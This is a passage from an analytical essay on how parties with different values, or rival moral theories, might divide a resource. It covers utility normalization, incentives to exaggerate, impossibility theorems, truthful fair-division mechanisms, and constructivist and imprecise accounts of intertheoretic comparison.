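Christiano suggested dividing some resources between theories now and leaving most of the negotiation to the future, when people may better understand how to combine values. But if the parties learn the size of the universe in the meantime, they can no longer insure each other against it. They could avoid this by agreeing now on how the division will depend on the size, but they would then have to settle much of the scale before gaining the understanding they were waiting for.

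## Whether parties gain by exaggerating

Any agreement about the scale depends on what the parties report about their values. Parties dividing a resource don't know each other's utility functions, and each has a reason to describe its own values in whatever way brings it more. MacAskill and colleagues set this problem aside for one person's moral uncertainty, because someone weighing several theories already knows each one's utility function, so a theory's stated preferences can't differ from its true ones.

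### Lies that survive normalization

In *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, the computer scientist Haris Aziz gives protection against lying as one reason to normalize utilities. If a rule maximizes the sum of raw utilities, a party that reports the highest number for every item gets every item. Aziz calls this kind of manipulation trivial. Normalization prevents it because multiplying all of a party's numbers by a thousand leaves its normalized utilities unchanged. A party can still gain by misreporting how much it values some items relative to others.

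Under range normalization, an honest report gives the diminishing view 25% of the resource. If its supporters claim that any share below 99% is worthless to them, they get 99%. (This is the all-or-nothing view, held insincerely.) By their real values, the lie raises their utility from 0.5 to 0.995. The linear view's supporters can use the same trick. If both sides do, the two claims tie, so let a coin decide who gets 99% and who gets 1%:

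| Who exaggerates | Linear view's true utility | Diminishing view's true utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Only the diminishing view | 0.01 | 0.995 |
| Only the linear view | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.547 |

Each side does better by exaggerating, whatever the other does. But when both exaggerate, the linear view does no better than it would under an equal split, and the diminishing view does worse than the 0.707 it would get from half of the resource.

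Banning implausible utility functions would not stop parties from gaining by exaggerating. Suppose every party has to report constant or diminishing returns. The diminishing view's supporters can then claim that they value every unit of the resource equally up to 99% of the total and have no use for the rest. If the linear view's supporters report honestly, this claim still wins the diminishing view 99%, because its reported gain from each unit up to that point is slightly more than the linear view's loss.

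Parties can also manipulate the list of options. When range normalization included a catastrophe that the diminishing view rates at −9, that view's share fell from 25% to 0.25%. Its supporters would gain by pretending not to mind the catastrophe, while the linear view's supporters would gain, without lying, by insisting that it belongs on the list. Under variance normalization, a party can duplicate every split it likes by drafting a second legal form for it. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* warns that any method that lists the possible actions or policies may be open to "adversarial enumeration".

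The Borda rule ignores utilities, so the way to lie is to rearrange one's ranking. Suppose two parties have weights of 51 and 49. The first ranks four options A, B, C, D, and the second ranks them B, A, C, D. Each can claim that the other's favourite is the worst option of all, and leave the rest of its ranking in order. Counting the options below each one gives these totals:

| Who lies | A | B | C | D | Winner |
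|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 251 | 249 | 100 | 0 | A |
| Only the second party | 153 | 249 | 149 | 49 | B |
| Both | 153 | 147 | 200 | 100 | C |

The second party gets its favourite by lying. If the first party also lies, C wins, although both parties prefer either A or B to C. C. L. Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) complained that such tactics turn voting into a "game of skill" (quoted in a lecture by Pacuit, 2012, in *PHIL 308S*).

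Pairwise voting would prevent this particular tactic, because A beats every other option by at least 51 to 49 however the second party ranks the options. But a party with 51% of the weight would always decide the outcome.

### The impossibility theorems

A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when there are at least three possible outcomes, every strategy-proof rule that always selects an efficient outcome is a dictatorship (as stated in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, 2015).

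The theorem covers rules that select a single outcome for certain. In *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (1978), Gibbard examined whether using lotteries avoids its conclusion. He required that each player have a strategy that is best whatever the others do. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2006), in *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes*, summarize his answer for rules that use only rankings. Every such rule that is strategy-proof is a random mixture of procedures in which one person's ranking determines the result and procedures in which only two outcomes, fixed in advance, can win. If the rule must also select any outcome that everyone likes best, it is a random dictatorship, in which each person has a fixed chance of deciding alone.

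Rules that add up utilities use more information than rankings, but parties can still gain by exaggerating, as Aanund Hylland showed in 1980. Dutta and colleagues give a simpler proof. They scale every utility function from 0 to 1, as range normalization does, and let the rule use all the resulting numbers. Random dictatorship is still the only rule that is strategy-proof and respects unanimous favourites. Dutta and colleagues also found exceptions when people can't notice utility differences below some minimum size, but as that minimum shrinks towards zero, any convergent sequence of these rules approaches random dictatorship.

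This result is disappointing for anyone who wants compromise. In an example from Dutta and colleagues, 1,000 people each have a different favourite but share the same second choice, which a random dictator never selects. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* also proves that no extension of random dictatorship to cases where people are indifferent between some options is both efficient and strategy-proof.

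In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) imagine a parliament in which each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. To keep influence proportional, they favour proportional chances voting, where an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Unless delegates make deals, they have no reason to vote for anything but their favourite option.

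The theorems assume that a party might have any utility function, but in the running example everyone knows that both sides want more of the resource. Giving each side half is then strategy-proof, because the split ignores what the parties report, and no other fixed division is better for both. But with several kinds of resource, splitting each one equally misses chances to trade, as it did when parties with familiar and exotic values divided nearby and distant resources.

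### When every party misreports

The economist Joel Sobel studies where lying leads if it is unavoidable. He treats the reports as moves in a game and looks for equilibria, sets of reports in which no party can do better by changing only its own report. *Manipulation of preferences and relative utilitarianism* (Sobel 2001) applies this approach to relative utilitarianism, which adds up the parties' utilities after scaling each party's from 0 to 1. Parties may report any utility function with constant or diminishing returns.

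Sobel compares the results with a market in which everyone starts with the same income and prices balance supply and demand. Any division that such a market could produce, given the parties' true utilities, is also an equilibrium outcome of the reporting game, though the exact theorem uses a slightly modified kind of market. He also gives conditions under which there are no other equilibrium outcomes, leaving aside randomized strategies.

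With only one resource, equal incomes buy equal shares, and lying leads to the same split. Either side can guarantee itself half by claiming that its utility rises steadily until it has half of the resource and then stops rising. On this report, it loses two units of utility for each unit of resource taken from its half. The other side could take some of that half only by reporting that its own utility still rises at least that fast beyond half. But a function with constant or diminishing returns that rises so fast has already reached its maximum of 1 at half, so it cannot rise any further.

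An equilibrium therefore gives the diminishing view 50%, rather than the 25% it would get if both sides were honest. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) had found the same connection with equal-income markets for two-party bargaining, under both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rules. Honest reports give the diminishing view 25%, 33.3% or 38.2% under the three rules, but strategic reports can take all three to 50%, and when they do, the choice of rule doesn't affect the outcome.

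The most useful lie under the two bargaining rules is the simpler one of claiming returns as close to constant as possible. Kibris (2002) notes that a party gains if its opponent is replaced by one with the same preferences over the goods but more sharply diminishing returns. If the diminishing view's supporters claim constant returns, both rules split the resource equally.

More extreme lies can backfire. Suppose lotteries are available and the diminishing view claims that any share below 99% of the resources is worthless. The Nash rule then gives it only a 50.5% chance of receiving 99%. By its true values, that chance is worth 0.503, less than the 0.577 it would get by being honest.

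### A party that does not know its opponents

All these lies rely on some knowledge of the other side. Stuart Armstrong reports in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that Owen Cotton-Barratt showed that variance normalization resists strategic distortion in certain circumstances, if a party doesn't know what the other value systems will be. Armstrong adds that he did not fully understand the point.

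The argument from voting power is a reason to think the claim could be true. Suppose a party has a small weight and no idea which options the others favour. If it reports a gap of r between two options whose true gap is g, its chance of changing the choice is proportional to r, but it gains g if the choice changes. Its expected gain over all pairs of options is therefore proportional to the average of r × g.

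Let g be the gap between an option's true value to a party and that party's average, and let r be the same gap in the values the party reports. A party does best when the average of r × g is largest. Variance normalization fixes the average of r², so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the best report makes every r the same positive multiple of g, which is what honest reporting does. Range normalization limits only the largest gap between reported values, so a party does best by rating every option above its true average at 1 and every option below it at 0.

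A traveller values Amsterdam at 0, Bangkok at 0.75 and Cardiff at 1. If she exaggerates by reporting Bangkok as 1, her expected gain rises by about 8% under range normalization but falls by about 3% under variance normalization.

This protection depends on ignorance. Between two known parties, variance normalization can be easier to exploit than range normalization, because a party that falsely claims to need 99% of the resource beats an honest party with linear utility, even with only about half as much weight.

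### Budgets of influence

Another remedy is to give every party the same number of points to distribute. Suppose two parties divide three regions, and each region goes to whoever puts more points on it:

| | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First party's true values | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| Second party's report | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| First party's best lie | 51 | 31 | 18 |

If the first party reports honestly, it wins the second and third regions, which are worth 60 to it. By lying, it wins the first and second, which are worth 75. A budget forces a party to give up points in one place to exaggerate in another, but a party that knows its rival's report can still gain by lying.

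Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, ran an early test of voting budgets for moral theories. They trained small neural networks by trial and error on simple grid versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to hit several people. In what they call Nash voting, each theory has its own network, which learns to distribute a fixed budget of votes for or against each action. The software multiplies each network's votes by the credence in its theory. Exaggeration is possible in this setup because a network trained to advance a theory can vote tactically.

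When the only choice was whether to divert a trolley towards one person, the networks voting on behalf of the two theories both spent all their votes on their preferred action, so the theory with more credence won however many people were on the main track. When a second trolley problem with unknown stakes was still to come, the networks sometimes saved votes in low-stakes cases, and the number of people began to affect the outcome.

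Another version added a compromise. The values were:

| Theory | Push a man in front of the trolley | Divert it into two people | Let it hit X people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

When the networks knew during training which theory they would face, Nash voting never chose the compromise of diverting the trolley, apart from minor glitches, even when credences were nearly equal. It sometimes did when the networks trained without that knowledge, which fits the idea that not knowing one's opponents discourages tactical voting. Variance voting, which calculates each theory's preferences directly and then normalizes them, readily chose the compromise.

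Ecoffet and Lehman also derive variance voting from budgets. Suppose a vote of size v uses v² of a theory's budget, and a theory's votes must be a rescaled copy of its true preferences. Theories that use their whole budgets then end up with the same average variance. The proof assumes that the sequence of situations is fixed in advance.

Variance voting had its own weakness, which was sensitivity to an option that neither theory would ever choose. When the experimenters added a "doomsday" action worth −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on deontology, variance voting often stopped diverting the trolley, while Nash voting was unaffected. If we calculate the effect under plain variance normalization for a single decision with five people on the main track, the credence in utilitarianism needed to divert the trolley towards one person rises from 50% to about 89%.

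These results illustrate how the rules can fail, but they don't show how often. Each variant had a single training run in a very small world, and Nash voting often failed to reach a stable equilibrium.

### Buying honesty with waste

When parties can't pay each other, a rule can still make lying costly by throwing some of the resource away. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, do this with their partial allocation mechanism. It starts from the division that maximizes the product of the parties' values, as the Nash solution does. It then works out what the others would have received if a given party had been absent, and lets that party keep only a fraction of its bundle. With equal weights, the fraction is

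(product of the others' values with the party present) / (product of their values without it)

The party's final value is this fraction times the value of its bundle. The numerator times the party's own value is the product of everyone's values, and the party can't affect the denominator. The party therefore does best when that product is as large as possible. The rule maximizes the product of the reported values, so lying can't raise the party's final value and may lower it by making the rule maximize the wrong product.

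The loss from keeping the parties honest depends on how much they compete. If two linear views share one resource, each would get half, but each view's presence halves what the other gets, so each keeps only a quarter. Half of the resource is wasted, and a fixed equal split would have been just as safe against exaggeration. With familiar and exotic values, each side gets 100 from its preferred region and would have had 101 if the other were absent. Each therefore keeps 100/101 of its region, a loss of about 1%.

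Cole and colleagues prove that every party receives at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the value it would get under the Nash division. With two equal parties, each receives at least half. They also show that no truthful mechanism can guarantee each of two parties more than three quarters of that value, and that this limit falls towards half as the number of parties grows.

The guarantee doesn't cover lies about how quickly returns diminish, which matter most in the running example. The mechanism withholds part of a party's bundle, and it requires knowing what fraction of the bundle's value to that party is lost as a result. Cole and colleagues can adapt it to diminishing returns, but only if the rate is already known. The mechanism also assumes that each party cares only about its own bundle. Supporters of a view centred on preventing suffering might see an unused galaxy as a benefit, so the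 threat of waste would not deter them.

Some lying may be tolerable. *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation* (Bei, Tao and colleagues, 2023) shows that under the Nash rule, a party can at most double its value by lying, if values add up across pieces of the resource. The paper also describes mechanisms between the Nash rule and partial allocation. One limits the gain from lying to 41% and guarantees each party about 61% of its value under the Nash division. For resources with fixed boundaries, no deterministic mechanism that limits the gain this tightly can guarantee more than 71%.

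Partial allocation is no longer truthful if parties can describe for themselves where one part of the resource ends and another begins. Bei and colleagues show that the best lie can then raise a party's value by at least 44% in some cases, but never by more than 172%.

### Adopting more extreme values

Armstrong says a value system has an incentive to lie if it would do better, by its own standards, with a different utility function in its place in the sum. This definition doesn't require deceit. Suppose the founders of an institution hold the diminishing view and can write any values they like into its charter. If they write that nothing below 99% is worth having, their successors will sincerely say so, and no investigation will catch them in a lie. Under range normalization against an honest linear view, the founders' utility rises from 0.5 to 0.995, the same as if they had lied.

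Giving successors new values has a drawback that lying avoids, because the successors will act on those values in every later decision. Offered a choice between 98% of the resource for certain and a one-in-fifty chance of 99%, they would take the gamble. By the founders' values, the gamble is worth about 0.02 and the certain share 0.99. Conversion is therefore most attractive when a single division leaves the successors little else to decide. It is less attractive if the other side may also convert its successors, since the founders would then expect 0.547, compared with 0.707 from an equal split.

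The parties could agree to use the values they held before anyone proposed a rule. That would remove the reward for converting, but it would require evidence about past values and would ignore people who had changed their minds for good reasons.

Dividing the resource into proportional shares removes the incentive to exaggerate at that stage, because a party's share doesn't depend on the values it reports. Parties can still gain somewhat by bluffing in the trades that follow. When the amount of resource was uncertain, both sides gained if supporters of the linear view guaranteed supporters of the diminishing view between about 0.467 and 0.5 units. The diminishing view's supporters could get a larger guarantee by convincing the other side that they would refuse 0.48, but no bluff could raise it above 0.5.

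## Whether any normalization is principled or only a convention

Even if every party reported its values honestly, someone would still have to choose a rule, and several rules look equally impartial. Amartya Sen raised this objection in 1970 to the zero-one rule, which sets everyone's worst option at 0 and best option at 1. He granted that the rule might seem fair but, as MacAskill and colleagues quote him, there are "other systems with comparable symmetry". One he gave sets the worst option at 0 and the sum of a person's utilities over all the options at 1. This equalizes the gap between each person's worst option and their mean utility, so it would give the diminishing view 14.1% of the resource instead of 25%.

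Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, also charged Lockhart's version of range normalization with arbitrariness. He raised other objections, such as that the ranking of two acts depends on which other acts are available, but most of these apply only to rules that set a new scale for each decision. The arbitrariness charge applies to broad rules too. The alternative Sepielli mentioned, equalizing the mean-to-best gap, would give the diminishing view 56.25%. All three rules treat the two views alike, but the largest share they give the diminishing view is four times the smallest.

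### What a normalization claims to do

How much it matters whether a normalization rule is only a convention depends on what the rule is for. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* distinguishes three purposes. A rule might describe how value systems really compare. It might correct the real comparisons so that no value system has too much influence. Or it might provide a scale where no real comparison exists, so that people can reach a decision.

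The charge is most damaging to a rule meant to describe how the value systems actually compare. Range normalization implies that k is 1 and variance normalization implies that it is about 0.82, so at most one of them is right, and symmetry isn't evidence for either. If two people had weighed their belongings in unknown units, assuming that each person's heaviest possession weighs the same would treat both lists alike, but it would probably be false. Fairness doesn't justify such an assumption either, since a theory, unlike a person, can't be treated unfairly, a point MacAskill and colleagues attribute to Sepielli.

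Using a rule that corrects real comparisons means deliberately replacing the true k with another value, so the rule's supporters have to justify the loss in total utility. If k is really 10, the best division has a total utility of 10.025. The 25% share from range normalization lowers the total to 8, and the 37.5% share from variance normalization lowers it to about 6.9. Wanting to avoid fanatical results isn't enough to justify losing a fifth or a third of the total, because a cap on extreme values could prevent those results and leave moderate differences in stakes alone. Supporters need to explain why they equalize completely and why they chose one statistic to equalize over another.

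If no real comparison exists, there is no true k to get wrong and no true total to reduce. MacAskill and colleagues think equal say is most plausible here. A critic can't object that some theories have higher stakes, since that would require the missing comparison. But for the same reason, no rule can make the gaps on two views the same size. It can only equalize some statistic of the numbers. The choice among several such statistics is still arbitrary, though there is no fact for it to get wrong.

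### Theories and the people who hold them

Sepielli's point has less force when the value systems belong to real parties, because a division can be unfair to the people who hold the diminishing view. Everyone else could reasonably ask for a limit on the influence of a "utility monster", a person whose preferences are so strong that every decision would go her way. But she could reasonably object to that limit, since she loses more than anyone else when a decision goes against her. Fairness may support some limit, but it doesn't determine which statistic to equalize.

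Normalization also doesn't settle whether to treat people or value systems equally. If a million people hold the linear view and a thousand hold the diminishing view, giving the two views equal weight gives each supporter of the diminishing view a thousand times as much influence as each supporter of the linear view. Weighting each view by its number of supporters would avoid this, but so would giving each person an equal share of the resource, which doesn't require utilities at all.

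Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues suggest that normalization could also help a government decide on a development programme that would raise people's wellbeing but damage the environment. If these two goods have no common measure, officials could normalize them to give each equal consideration. Nobody can be unfair to wellbeing or to the environment as such, so the officials can't defend the method as fair, only as a way to reach a decision. If they were settling a dispute between farmers and conservationists, they could also say that they owed both groups a hearing.

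### What the axioms settle

Theorems that derive particular rules from general conditions are the obvious reply to the charge that any normalization is only a convention. They do narrow the choice. The formal arguments about equal say support neither of the alternatives that Sen and Sepielli named, and without those two, the shares range from 25% to 41% instead of 14% to 56%.

Choosing among the remaining rules requires choosing which axioms to accept. Under the invariance axiom that Börgers and Choo use to derive range normalization, the traveller's opinion of Bangkok can't affect how much her preference for Cardiff over Amsterdam counts. Supporters of variance normalization think it should. Both answers seem reasonable, but they contradict each other, and a theorem that assumes one can't show that it is right.

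A defender can rightly reply that every ethical argument rests on premises someone could reject, but the parties here can work out how each premise will affect their share. Supporters of the linear view keep 75% of the resource if everyone accepts invariance and 62.5% under variance normalization, so they have a motive to find invariance obvious.

Stuart Armstrong worked with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord to find a principled rule, but he reports in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that "in a certain sense, this work failed". No normalization was clearly better than the others in every way. No efficient method except dictatorship is immune to lying or independent of irrelevant alternatives. Range normalization passes all three tests on which the rules differ (mirror images, duplicate options and irrelevant details), although Armstrong calls it the "dumbest" of the rules. His favourite,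 which equalizes the gap between mean and best utility, fails two of the tests.

A different list of tests would favor a different normalization. A commenter on the essay proposes testing whether the scale can be estimated from a random sample of options, and thinks some kind of variance would do best. A sample usually gives a fair idea of the typical spread but can easily miss the best and worst options. Armstrong's list also omits the case of Sophie and the murderer, which counts heavily against range normalization.

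### Scales that a person constructs

*Constructivism about Intertheoretic Comparisons* (Riedener 2019) defends a position between discovering the scale and stipulating it. On this account, comparisons between theories result from an ideal deliberation about what a person who is unsure between them ought to do given her uncertainty, and they don't hold independently of her. The deliberation follows norms of good reasoning, such as conservatism, which favours revising one's existing beliefs as little as possible.

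In the running example, suppose someone has equal credence in the linear and diminishing views, and judges that the diminishing view should get 40% of the resource. If she maximizes the sum, this judgment sets k at 0.79. With that k, the diminishing view should get only 10% if her credence in the linear view rises to two thirds. She may find that too low and think 25% would be right. But 25% requires a k of 0.5, which would give the diminishing view everything when her credences are equal. Her two judgments would then conflict, so she would have to revise at least one. For a constructivist, the k she would reach after ideal reflection is the correct one for her, and there is no further fact for it to match.

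MacAskill and colleagues objected that Ross reverses the order of explanation by inferring the stakes from judgments about what to do. Riedener's constructivist account can answer this objection because it accepts that those judgments explain the stakes. It also doesn't need a universal scale of choice-worthiness that exists apart from anyone's beliefs.

One drawback is that two careful people with the same credences could reach different scales without either being mistaken. Another is that someone with no firm judgments about mixed cases has little to construct a scale from, so many values of k may remain acceptable even after ideal reflection.

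The account is harder to extend to several parties. The comparisons that Aboodi considers justified come from one person who built every hypothesis from a single unit. Parties who share a resource are peers who disagree, and they have no single deliberation in common. After careful reflection, supporters of the linear view might settle on a k of 2, which gives the diminishing view 6.25% of the resource, while supporters of the diminishing view might settle on 0.6, which gives it 69%. The parties would then need a way to choose between the two results.

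### Theories with no gaps to scale

Carr (2022), in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, thinks the lack of a common unit is the easier of two problems. The harder one arises when some theories measure the gaps between options and others only rank them. If one theory assigns two acts −83 and 23, and another only ranks the first act above the second, the second theory has no numbers to average with the first theory's. Using only ranks discards the first theory's information about the size of the gap. Inventing numbers for the second theory, as rescaling Borda scores to match utilities does, attributes gaps to it that it doesn't contain.

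Carr doubts that many credible theories only rank options. Such a theory could place giving $5,000 to a malaria charity above giving $4,999, and both above bombing a school, but it couldn't imply that the second gap is larger than the first. She finds this absurd. A more plausible theory might contain some information about the sizes of gaps without fixing them exactly, and she represents it with a set of utility functions instead of one. She compares this to giving Chile's latitude as 17 to 56 degrees south. Chile has no single true latitude, so the range doesn't express doubt about what it is.

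These sets create a new difficulty. Suppose someone has equal credence in two theories, and each theory has two utility functions in its set. To calculate an expected value, she has to pair a function from one theory with a function from the other. In Carr's example, the results are:

| Function from Theory 1 | Function from Theory 2 | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
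| First | First | 4.5 | 1 |
| Second | Second | 0 | 2 |
| First | Second | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Second | First | 2 | 1.5 |

One well-known rule permits any option that is best on at least one pairing. Under this rule, both options are permissible if only the top two pairings count, but the person must choose A if only the bottom two count. Neither theory seems to determine which pairings count, so Carr worries that the decision depends on features of the model that correspond to nothing in morality.

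Counting all four pairings avoids having to choose among them but can ignore real connections between theories. Suppose someone is sure that either generosity or fiscal responsibility matters but doesn't know which, and a small gift for a friend shows some of both. Under one of the four pairings, the gift scores low whichever of the two matters. The rule would then let her prefer an act that shows neither quality but produces slightly more happiness.

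Carr suggests setting theories aside and having the person compare hypotheses about the act directly, such as that it is "okay, though nothing to applaud" or "downright monstrous", and stipulate how far apart they are. This extends the proposal that Aboodi criticized, and his reply still applies when the values belong to different people.

Carr's framework also applies when each theory is precise but the comparison between them isn't. If every positive k is admissible in the running example, any division that gives the diminishing view some resources is best for some k. The rule therefore permits nearly every division, whereas a convention would at least select one.

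Keeping k constant would also prevent waste. Suppose the parties divide two resources of equal size, one after the other, and each party's total utility is the sum of its utilities from the two. If they set k at 0.5 for the first and 2 for the second, the linear view gets a total utility of 0.94 and the diminishing view gets 1.25. If they set k at 0.75 both times, both do better, with 1.11 and 1.33. Carr discusses a stricter rule, Caprice, which permits a series of choices only if they are all best according to a single function in the set. Any constant k meets this condition. Like Gustafsson's argument for a constant exchange rate, this gives the parties a reason to adopt some scale and keep it, but no reason to favour one scale over another.

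### Agreeing on a convention in advance

A scale for dividing resources is a less neutral convention than a rule about which side of the road to drive on. Drivers care much more that everyone keeps to the same side than which side it is, whereas every choice of scale favours someone. The natural remedy is to choose the scale before anyone knows whom it will favour.

The parties would have to agree on a rule and on its inputs. Range normalization requires a list of the options that count, variance normalization also requires a measure over those options, and a bargaining rule requires a baseline. Almost every rule also requires weights, so the parties would have to decide whether standing belongs to people or to value systems.

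How much should the parties know when they choose? Suppose they don't even know which view they will hold. Someone with an even chance of holding either would want to maximize the average of the two utilities:

½ × k(1 − y) + ½ × √y

This formula contains k. To decide whether a larger share for one view is worth a smaller share for the other, she needs the comparison that the convention was supposed to replace.

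Suppose instead that the parties know their own values but not whom they will share with. Each can judge conventions by its own utilities, without comparing them to anyone else's. But supporters of the linear view can see that they will do better under equal ranges than under equal variances whenever they meet the diminishing view, and supporters of the diminishing view can see that they will do better under equal variances. The argument from voting power doesn't resolve this disagreement. It may show that variance normalization gives each value system the same expected gain from a little more weight, but it doesn't show that parties would choose an equal gain over a larger one.

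Agreement is easier if each party expects to be on both sides. Suppose two parties will divide two resources separately. Each has constant returns from one resource and diminishing returns from the other, with the roles reversed, and each considers all of one resource as good as all of the other. If the convention gives a share y to whoever has diminishing returns, each party's total utility is (1 − y) + √y:

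| Convention | Share for diminishing returns | Each party's total utility |
|---|---|---|
| Equal ranges | 25% | 1.250 |
| Nash product | 33.3% | 1.244 |
| Equal variances | 37.5% | 1.237 |
| Equal worst-to-mean gaps | 14.1% | 1.234 |
| Equal shares | 50% | 1.207 |
| Equal mean-to-best gaps | 56.25% | 1.188 |

Both parties would choose equal ranges without comparing their gains with each other's, since each only weighs what it gains in one division against what it loses in the other. They choose range normalization here because they consider the two resources equally valuable. If each thought the resource with constant returns was worth three quarters as much as the other, both would prefer a share of 44.4%. If only one of them thought so, they could agree to reject every convention that gives a share below 25% or above 44.4%, but they would still disagree about the rest.

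Parties who divide a cosmic future once can't expect to change places like this. They could bargain over the convention, but they would need a rule for that bargain too. Suppose they use range normalization to choose among the six conventions above and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. The shares on offer run from 14.1% to 56.25%, so they scale each view's utilities by the gap between those two divisions. The Nash product then gives the largest total, so range normalization doesn't select itself. The Nash product does select itself if the parties measure gains relative to having nothing, but this is weak support for it because dictatorship also selects itself when the dictator chooses.

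If the alternative is to fight, the parties may still have reason to accept a convention even when no argument favors it over the others. Suppose a conflict would give each side an even chance of winning but would destroy 40% of the resource. The diminishing view's supporters would then prefer any guaranteed share above 15% to fighting, and the linear view's supporters would prefer any split that gave the other side less than 70%. Both sides should therefore prefer six of the seven conventions, all but equal worst-to-mean gaps, to a fight over which one to use. But if the linear view's supporters had an 80% chance of winning and a conflict destroyed nothing, they would refuse to give up more than 20% of the resource, and equal worst-to-mean gaps would be the only one of the seven that both sides could accept.
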